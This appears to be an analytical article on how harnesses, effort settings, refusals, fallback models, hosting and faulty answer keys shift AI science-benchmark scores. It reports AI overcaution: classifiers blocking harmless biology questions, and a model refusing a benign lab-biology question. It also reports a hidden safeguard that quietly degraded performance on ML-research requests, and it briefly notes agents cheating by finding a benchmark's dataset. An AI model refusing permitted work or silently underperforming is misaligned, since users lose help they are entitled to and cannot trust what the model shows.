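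*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the French technology outlet LeMagIT, concludes that neither of the independent testers Artificial Analysis and Vals AI found a major advance. According to LeMagIT, Astra's strengths were agentic programming and a lower hallucination rate. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Astra at 63.1% on the company's main index, behind Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0%. By contrast, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index at 166, with Fable 5.1 second at 164.

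These indexes give different results partly because they contain different tests, and none is mainly about science. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published more relevant scores, from three tests with scientific content. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 was Astra's closest rival.

| Test | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 63% | 59% |
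| CritPt v2, hardest problems | 40 | 72% | 61% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 64% | 68% |

Astra led on the two tests that most resemble research, which supports OpenAI's claim. But both tests have few problems, and neither lead is clearly distinguishable from chance. The 11-point lead on CritPt v2 amounts to between four and five problems. Opus 5.5's lead on HLE-Diamond is distinguishable from chance if the two models' results are as correlated as usual, though that exam also covers the humanities.

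### What a different harness does

Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The most extreme recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with 135 abstract environments whose rules the model has to work out by experiment. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, reports two results for GPT-6 Astra from the test's organisers, ARC Prize. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at max effort, and the run cost $26,098. It scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's interface at high effort, and that run cost $18,817. The adapter passes the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier reasoning.

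Effort went down when the harness changed, so this wasn't a clean experiment. But lower effort usually lowers a score, so the harness is the likely cause of the whole 37-point gain. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher in the adapted setup, with 100% compared with 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz also gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup, which puts Fable ahead of Astra in the harness that both models used. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would mix the effect of the setup with the difference between the models.

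Smaller changes to the interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its models gain up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API, and a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference between two interfaces on a test called tau-bench. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface as the standard for its own benchmarks. This keeps conditions uniform but may lower the scores of OpenAI's models by a few points on agent tasks.

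For science, the clearest evidence comes from older models. Princeton University hosts HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, and the HAL team reproduces the results listed there. One of HAL's benchmarks, *ScienceAgentBench*, has 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 peer-reviewed publications. The leaderboard ranks combinations of model and harness, and seven model settings appear twice, apparently because the team ran them in two harnesses.

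| Model and effort | Higher score | Cost | Lower score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 33.3% | $12 | 9.8% | $31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.4% | $12 | 17.6% | $48 |
| o4-mini, low | 27.5% | $4 | 19.6% | $77 |
| o4-mini, high | 27.5% | $11 | 21.6% | $76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.5% | $7 | 6.9% | $69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | $7 | 10.8% | $41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | $2 | 1.0% | $56 |

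The top scores for o3 and for o4-mini at low effort come from a harness called SAB Self-Debug, and the other high scores probably do as well. If so, the second harness lowered every model's score while costing 3 to 27 times as much. It also changed the ranking, with o3 falling from first of the seven to fifth and o4-mini at high effort rising from joint third to first.

That reversal is probably more than luck. The drop for o3 is 17.6 points larger than the drop for o4-mini at high effort, which slightly exceeds the unpaired margin of error of about 16 points. But the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because o3 was singled out only after the results for all seven pairs were known.

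HAL's intervals don't help settle such questions. HAL calls them confidence intervals but defines them as the lowest and highest score across runs, and each of the 19 entries has only one run. Even with two runs, the range would contain the model's long-run average on those tasks only about half the time, and with three runs, about three quarters of the time. No such range includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For o3's 34 passes out of 102, the 95% Wilson interval is 25% to 43%, which contains six of the other nine scores in the top ten. The other three are less than three points outside it.

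Failures in the test environment can also look like failures of the model. An agent works inside a virtual machine or container, which needs the right software and enough memory. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored anything from 67% to 71% on the full set. A faulty environment can also make a task impossible or let the agent cheat. An agent with web access may even find the original dataset. Epoch AI thinks the environment usually matters less than the harness, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat on many tasks.

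### Terminal-Bench-Science in two harnesses

Terminal-Bench-Science scores for current models come from two test setups. The official leaderboard mostly uses the developers' own agents. Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line and little else. It allows 1,000 steps per task and stops any command after 30 seconds, so the model has to run longer computations in the background. Both setups run all 70 tasks three times each.

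| Model, at max effort | Official leaderboard | Harness there | Artificial Analysis, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | Codex | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | Claude Code | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.7% | Codex | 13% |

The order stays the same, and the gap between the top two hardly changes. Both leading models score four to five points lower in the common harness. If trials agree about as often as in the coding and mathematics experiments, the margin of error is about five points for each model's drop and about 3.5 points for the average of the two. The developers' own harnesses therefore probably do help, by a similar amount for each model. (The DeepSeek row may compare two versions of the model, because Artificial Analysis tested one labelled 1017.)

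This harness effect is as large as the lead it could distort. Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% in Claude Code and Astra scored 63% in mini-SWE-agent, so a table that compared these two scores without accounting for the different harnesses would put Opus first.

The official leaderboard gives OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, an advantage by running their models in their own harnesses. Snorkel AI lists DeepSeek's models in OpenAI's Codex, the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini in mini-SWE-agent. A handicap of about five points could easily change the order of the models scoring between 7% and 16%, but it can't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash is more than 50 points behind Astra.

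Changing the harness can change the result of a close comparison between models, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older coding benchmark. Terminal-Bench published scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in two harnesses, and R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports a third comparison that Anthropic ran.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 83.4% | 83.1% |
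| Terminus 2, from the Terminal-Bench team | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent, run by Anthropic | About 81% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. None of these gaps can be distinguished from noise, so the change in order could be due to chance. OpenAI reports 88.0% for GPT-5.5, which is higher than any of these scores. The model therefore has four published scores on the same test, and they span almost ten points.

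### Effort settings and cost

The effort setting can change a model's score more than the harness does. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points between the same two settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20. Science tests make up a quarter of the index, so it is only a rough guide to performance on scientific work.

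Comparing each model at its highest setting favours developers whose models can be run at the highest cost. At max effort, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55. But Sol costs only $1.27 per task at max effort, and for about the same money Opus 5.5 can run only at low effort, where it scores 35, 20 points behind Sol. On the science tests at max effort, Sol scores 58% to Opus 5.5's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and leads by 69% to 61% on the hardest CritPt v2 problems.

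More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. GPT-6 Astra achieved the leading score on CritPt v2, 72%, at high effort, a setting below max. On *ScienceAgentBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven to eight points more at high effort than at its standard setting. However, o4-mini scored the same at low and high effort in one harness, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored a point less at high. Each of these *ScienceAgentBench* scores comes from a single run of 102 tasks, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance variation.

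The names of the settings also aren't comparable between companies. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, another HAL leaderboard, defines "high" as a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens and "low" as 1,024 for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI's models use OpenAI's own settings, so "high" can mean very different amounts of reasoning in neighbouring rows. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, always runs general-purpose agents at medium effort in *AstaBench*, its set of tests for science agents. Testers can't always control the setting because, according to Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page, some harnesses adjust the effort automatically.

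Models on the official Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard rank differently by cost per success than by score. Cost per success is the total cost of a run divided by the number of trials passed.

| Model | Trials passed, of 210 | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 143 | $4,997 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 133 | $4,874 | $37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 | $6,250 | $74 |
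| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $6,990 | $111 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $4,220 | $90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45 | $14,180 | $315 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $386 | $12 |

By this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes first, at a third of Astra's price. In the physical sciences it ties Opus 5 at 27.5%, for $119 against about $1,850. Its low price per pass doesn't make it a substitute for Astra, because spending more on a model doesn't help with tasks it can't do. But laboratories that can check results cheaply could try the inexpensive model first and pay for the expensive one only when the first one fails.

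Published costs also depend on accounting choices. HAL leaves out the discounts that developers give for text their models have already processed, while Artificial Analysis includes them. This can change the cost of long agent tasks considerably, because agents send the same transcript repeatedly. Models also differ in speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model at the top of the index takes 44 minutes per task, against a median of 13 for comparable models.

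### A common harness or the developer's own

Testers disagree about which harness gives the fairer comparison. Epoch AI recommends running all models in one standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, to compare them, and using the leading products, such as Claude Code, to find out the most that AI can currently do.

A common harness is meant to prevent a model from leading because its developer built better software for running the test. Epoch AI adds that tailoring the harness to each model tempts testers to keep adjusting it until the score rises, so the score then reflects how long they spent adjusting.

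However, a standard harness may not suit every model equally. Ai2 noticed that GPT-5 did well in ReAct, a widely used style of agent that alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and speculated that OpenAI had trained it for that style. If so, a standard harness in that style would favor the developer that had trained for it. A standard harness can also withhold something a model needs, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. A test that discards Astra's reasoning between steps is of little use to a scientist who runs Astra with that reasoning preserved.

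Even "the developer's own harness" can be ambiguous, because a developer may have more than one. OpenAI makes both Codex and ChatGPT, and on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial spreadsheets, Astra scores 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. A customer who read the Codex score and then used ChatGPT would see half the performance on these tasks.

Artificial Analysis uses common harnesses for its science tests, but its index of coding agents runs GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code. Running the same tasks both ways would be better than using either setup alone, because the difference shows how much a result depends on the harness. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra is ahead of Opus 5.5 in both setups, so the harness probably doesn't explain its lead. The lead is still too small to rule out chance.

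### Who pays the testers

Independent testers need money, computing credits and often the cooperation of the companies they test. Epoch AI says philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, while dedicated grants and commissioned work fund certain projects. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, provided the credits for the Epoch AI newsletter's experiments on such companies. Epoch AI disclosed this and said it kept full editorial control.

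Artificial Analysis has closer ties to the industry. It launched a benchmark of office work with Google DeepMind in November, and IBM and Nvidia were among the launch partners of its cybersecurity index, which includes benchmarks that partners contributed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It probably also needs early access to models to publish results on launch day, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, and a developer could refuse that access next time. None of this shows that its scores are biased. Its launch-day results for Astra were unflattering, and Google's models lead only one of its science tests, VIALS-AA.

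Terminal-Bench-Science has ties mostly to OpenAI's competitors. Terminal-Bench thanks Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), SpaceXAI and Z.ai (which makes GLM) for API credits that supported the leaderboard. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the benchmark's leaders, works at both Stanford and Anthropic. OpenAI is not listed as a donor, but its model ranks first, so any effect the ties had on the scores was too small to put a donor's model first.

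Two websites can also publish the same measurement. Epoch AI takes its SciCode scores from Artificial Analysis, so a matching number on both sites is not independent confirmation. The two sets of Terminal-Bench-Science scores are much better evidence, because separate teams ran the models in different harnesses and got the same ranking.

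## Refusals, fallback models and hosting of open-weight models

Two testers who use the same harness and effort setting can still test different systems under one model name. A question sent to Claude Fable 5.1 may be answered by another Claude model or refused. Different companies host the same open-weight model, and they don't all run it the same way. In published comparisons, refusals mainly affect Anthropic's scores in biology and chemistry, while differences between hosts can affect open-weight models' scores in any subject.

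### Harmless questions that models refuse

Anthropic checks requests to its Fable models with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and can stop the main model from responding. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards rather than wait until they were precise.

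A small test in seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives an idea of how broad the classifiers were. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The classifiers blocked 43, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 9 of 15 in college chemistry, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. In virology, where some caution makes sense, they blocked 11 of 15. That is fewer than in high-school biology, but with 15 questions per subject the difference could be chance.

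Fable 5 also has no result on a test of how well models judge their own uncertainty, because it refused on biosafety grounds. The test asked for the size of various bird genera, families and orders. The results cover six other models.

Refusals also occur outside the Fable line. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) tested several models on a question from clinical metagenomics, which looks for infections by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample. The question was how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells so that an enzyme can remove their DNA, and why this works best in salty solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their answers between 60% and 85%.

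Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best grades, but only at max effort. At high effort, the setting used for Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both scored 75% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60%. One question graded by one judge is not enough to rank the models. But a laboratory that works on this kind of problem would get nothing from Opus 5.5, however well it does on a science benchmark.

### Three ways to score a blocked question

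Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions it attempts, but its safeguards block 5% of all the questions. If the tester counts the blocked questions as wrong, the score is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. If the tester drops them, the score is 90%. If a weaker model answers them instead and gets 80% right, the score is 85.5% + 0.05 × 80%, or 89.5%.

Dropping the blocked questions instead of counting them as wrong raises the score by 4.5 points. On GPQA Diamond, a lead of 4.2 points can separate two models near 90% at a typical correlation, so the scoring rule alone could create or remove a resolved difference. Running more trials doesn't reduce this effect. Without safeguards, the model could score anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5%, depending on how many of the blocked questions it would have got right, and none of the three scores measures that ability.

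Vals AI's results for Fable 5 are a far more extreme case. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that because of frequent refusals, the company let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The Batch newsletter's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure. This lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.2 points on Vals AI's main index, but by 37.6 points on GPQA Diamond, from 93.2% (second place) to 55.6% (94th place).

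Opus 4.8 earned those 37.6 points, so it supplied about two in five of the correct answers in Fable 5's 93.2% score. The safeguards must have blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. If Vals AI had dropped the blocked questions, Fable 5 would have scored between 89% and 100%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether Fable 5 was better or worse than its rivals at graduate-level science.

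Dropping blocked questions is reasonable only if they resemble the others, and they usually don't. LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, ran Fable 5.1 on its own biology benchmarks the day the model was released. It reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the model almost always refused tasks on pathogens and often refused tasks on human genomes, but never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On TxBench-PP, a benchmark of drug-discovery tasks, the model answered 7 of 100. LatchBio sensibly declined to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically from results like these, and instead described differences in reasoning on individual tasks.

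The harness also affects refusals. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all of LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity. Running both models in the same harness would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

A tester who drops tasks should drop the same ones for every model. On Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work, the evaluators also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus 4.8 stepping in. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all the tasks, with Opus 4.8 filling in for Fable 5 on the rest, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. Fable 5's deficit grew from 1 point to 2, though both gaps are small. OpenAI's November comparison on the same test left out nine tasks for Fable 5.2. It would be easier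 to interpret if OpenAI had also given Astra's score without those nine.

Artificial Analysis handles ordinary server errors with retries and manual reviews. It acknowledges that questions blocked by every available API may lower a closed model's score, but calls the effect immaterial. That may be true of most models, but without a fallback, the effect on Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score would have been very large.

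### What "max with fallback" measures

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists the top Fable entry as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". Adaptive reasoning means the model adjusts how long it reasons to suit each request. Default fallback means Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The score can therefore include answers from up to three models.

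The fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across the Artificial Analysis index. Their share of the answers could be higher or lower, because tasks differ in length. For Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis counted tasks instead and found fallbacks in about 8% of them, mostly science questions, but in only 2% of tasks on a test of office work. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but this was a poor guide for scientists because it was an average over all users, most of whom presumably don't ask about biology.

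In the same listing, Fable 5.1 scores 53 on the index and Opus 5 scores 51. On questions where Opus 5 answered for Fable 5.1, the index compares Opus 5 with itself, which pulls the two scores together. The two-point lead therefore probably understates how much better Fable's underlying model is. It may still be a fair estimate of what a customer gains by switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, if the customer's work triggers the safeguards about as often as the index does.

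Whether customers get a fallback depends on how they use the model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the API returned a refusal unless the programmer had turned the fallback on. In agent tasks, the switch could happen after Fable had done some of the work, so both models could have contributed to a pass. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what.

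Anthropic's own science scores for Fable 5.1 also come from the model combined with its fallbacks. The launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Anthropic ran the model with its production safeguards on. When a safeguard intervened, Opus 5 completed biology tasks and Opus 4.8 completed cybersecurity tasks. On two benchmarks outside science, an intervention instead meant a score of zero. Anthropic says that its safeguards probably lowered Fable's results.

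The launch page doesn't say how many science tasks Opus 5 completed, but a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Terminal-Bench-Science has 19 life sciences tasks out of 70. Suppose that all 19 went to Opus 5 and that it passed 29% of them, its average on the whole benchmark. Fable 5.1 would then have passed about 61% of the other 51 tasks. If it could have done as well in the life sciences, Anthropic's safeguards would account for most of GPT-6 Astra's 12-point lead in the developers' figures. This is an extreme case, since the safeguards probably let some of the 19 tasks through. A count of the interventions would show how many tasks went to Opus 5.

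A score for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, would be even more useful. Anthropic's launch table gives one only for the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, a gap of about three of the benchmark's 66 tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

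For biology, outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to bind to 12 targets, and nearly half of the proteins bound, according to the launch page. Fable would pass research questions of this kind to an Opus model.

OpenAI's models also exist in several versions. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes variants of a single checkpoint, or saved set of model parameters. One variant had its biology classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full safeguards that customers get. SecureBio excluded refused questions from its knowledge scores and warned that these scores don't describe the help available to ordinary users. To interpret a biology score for "GPT-6.2 Astra", readers therefore need to know which variant produced it and how refusals were handled, as they do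 with Claude.

### One open-weight model on eleven hosts

The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people pay a hosting company to run them. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested whether the choice of host affects a model's score. It ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high effort 32 times on each host, using the 30 questions of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores from the first results and from an update on 20 August.

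| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

The first results span 56.7 points, or 13.3 without CompactifAI. Parasail's median is only one question (3.3 points) below the best, which may reflect a very small difference. Azure's 13-point deficit has to come from the way it ran the model, because every host got the same questions and chance would typically move the median of 32 runs by less than two points.

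Azure's problem was in its serving software, which loads the model and handles requests. An employee confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program. That version ignored the effort setting, so every request for high effort ran at medium. After Azure updated the software, its score matched those of the best hosts. Anyone who had tested the model on Azure before the update would have published a medium-effort score labelled as high effort, even if they had set up the test correctly.

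CompactifAI's score is probably related to compression. A model consists of billions of numbers, and a host can save memory by storing each in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the stored numbers are rounded versions of the originals. CompactifAI sells highly compressed models and advertised that they kept their original accuracy. Willison points out that even customers who know a host's level of quantization can't predict how well the model will perform, because so much else varies.

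Prompt templates are another source of error. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers for the start of each message and each use of a tool. The host's software inserts these markers and has to follow the format the developer used in training. If it gets a detail wrong, the model may still chat normally but make tool calls that the software can't read. Scores would drop most on agent benchmarks, because every step depends on a tool call. OpenAI has since published a test that hosts can run to check that they handle gpt-oss correctly.

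Hosts also set their own token limits, so the same model may have room to finish its reasoning on one host but not on another. Input limits can matter too. In a test on long PDF documents, Artificial Analysis normally sends page images at 150 dots per inch but goes as low as 72 when the model or the provider can't accept more. A host's limit could therefore cause a model to misread a small axis label on a chart.

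These effects complicate any claim about how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. A closed model that got 29 of the 30 mathematics questions right would have beaten gpt-oss-120b by one question on most hosts, but by five on Azure before the repair. To find out what an open-weight model can do, testers should use the developer's own service or a host that reproduces its results. Buyers should test the host they plan to use, because a model that scores well on one host may score worse on another.

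In biology, the error can go the other way. Open-weight models answered questions that Opus 5.5 refused, which is one of their main practical advantages, and benchmarks hide this when they drop blocked questions or let a fallback model answer them. Constantinides and Quick used the open-weight models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosts, so those models' grades also depend partly on the hosts.

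The 2025 results show that a host can lower a model's score by more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. However, they are too old to help anyone choose a host today, and mathematics is not the subject most sensitive to faulty tool calls.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In August 2025, Azure customers saw a large change in the output of gpt-oss-120b, although the model itself had not changed. The output of closed models can change in the same way, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out why.

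Anthropic suspended Fable 5 soon after its release and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Mercor, a company that publishes tests of professional work, had scores from before and after the change. In its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the restored model scores 54.8% on the software test APEX-SWE, about ten points lower than in June. Almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on APEX-Agents, a test of office and professional tasks, went from 43.6% to 43.3%, well within the margin of error. The new classifier is the obvious explanation, because the loss was in the kind of work it was most likely to interrupt.

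Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, mainly on health and educational questions. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A GPQA Diamond run in late August could therefore have given a different score from Vals AI's June run, even though both would have been labeled Fable 5, because Fable 5 itself would have answered more questions and a newer model would have answered the rest.

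Anthropic announced these changes, so a careful tester could have repeated the affected benchmarks. Unannounced restrictions are harder to deal with. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that, without notifying the user, made it less effective on requests related to building frontier language models. According to Willison, Anthropic apologised after an outcry and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Before then, a tester who measured Fable 5 on machine-learning research could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

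A tester can keep an open-weight system unchanged by saving the weights, serving software and settings, and can then rerun it a year later. Testers can't do this with a closed model, so the best available check is to rerun a fixed set of questions at intervals and record which model answered each one. If the scores shifted by more than run-to-run variance, the tester would know that something had changed and could use the record of fallbacks to see whether the safeguards were involved.

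## Checks of questions, graders and task selection

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly gets no credit, and repeating the test or switching the company that hosts the model doesn't change that. Repeats also can't reveal a biased choice of tasks or a grader that scores one developer's models too generously. Finding these problems requires inspecting the benchmark itself, and researchers have published several such inspections of Humanity's Last Exam.

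### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the exam's questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a question reached human reviewers only if the leading models of the time failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check. The public exam contains 2,500 of them. Reviewers didn't have to verify the full solution to each question.

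A question with a wrong answer key can easily pass such a check, because a model that answers correctly is counted as having failed. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that the models were marked as failing all of them. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed, even though contributors' keys were right 97% of the time.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. About 29% had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, it may well be a solid, and published figures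 for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, replied with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure was 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to flag a question. They argue that a lone reviewer may not know of an old paper that supports the answer, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which nobody can look up. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on a sample of 200 questions. The 95% interval for that sample is 11% to 21%.

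Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. FutureHouse counted conflicts with the literature, while in the exam's review, question writers could defend their answers. Expert disagreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, but even the exam's own estimate amounts to about 385 disputed questions out of 2,500.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on it. Outside experts checked each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores.

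One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. If both are the same model, the acceptance rate should in theory be exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because rounding differs between computations on a graphics processor. Rounding differences can lower the rate in practice, but they aren't a property of the method.

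The table shows how the corrections changed the scores of five models on the questions without images. "Repaired questions" are those where the question or the answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
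| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 on the whole exam, so the repaired questions must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. These shares are close to the higher estimates for chemistry and biology, though they include some questions where only the notation was faulty.

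The errors affected some models more than others. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first, although its final lead of two points over Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error. On the whole exam, the order didn't change, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Gemini and Opus had matched more of the faulty keys, for reasons that aren't clear from the data. The corrected scores may also be somewhat too high, because the models' own attempts were used to help identify which questions to repair.

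HLE-Diamond is the official response to these problems. The exam's makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000 of them. Artificial Analysis now uses this version in its index, but its description doesn't include an estimate of how many errors remain. Scores on the smaller set are also less precise. For a model that scores 65%, the standard error is 1.5 points on 1,000 questions and 1.0 on the full exam's 2,158 text questions. The loss of precision is worthwhile if the cleaning removed most of the wrong answer keys, since a larger sample can't correct them.

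### How bad keys cap the score

Let b be the share of questions with a wrong key. If a model answers a share q of the sound questions correctly, and on the bad questions gives the same wrong answer as the key a share w of the time, then

score = (1 − b)q + bw

A perfect model has q = 1 and w = 0, so it scores 1 − b. With 5% bad keys, it gets 95%.

Wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys. Model A answers 98% of the other 950 correctly and model B 96%, which gives A 931 points and B 912. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, A matches the key once and B matches it 25 times, perhaps because B learned from the same mistaken sources as the people who wrote the questions. B therefore finishes ahead, with 937 points to A's 932. Repeating the test, even a thousand times, would not correct the ranking,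 because the keys would still be wrong.

The reversal is possible because both models are close to the cap. If A solved 80% of the sound questions and B 60%, A would lead by 190 questions, and the 50 bad questions could not overturn that. If both models matched the bad keys equally often, the measured gap would still shrink slightly, from 20 percentage points to 19.

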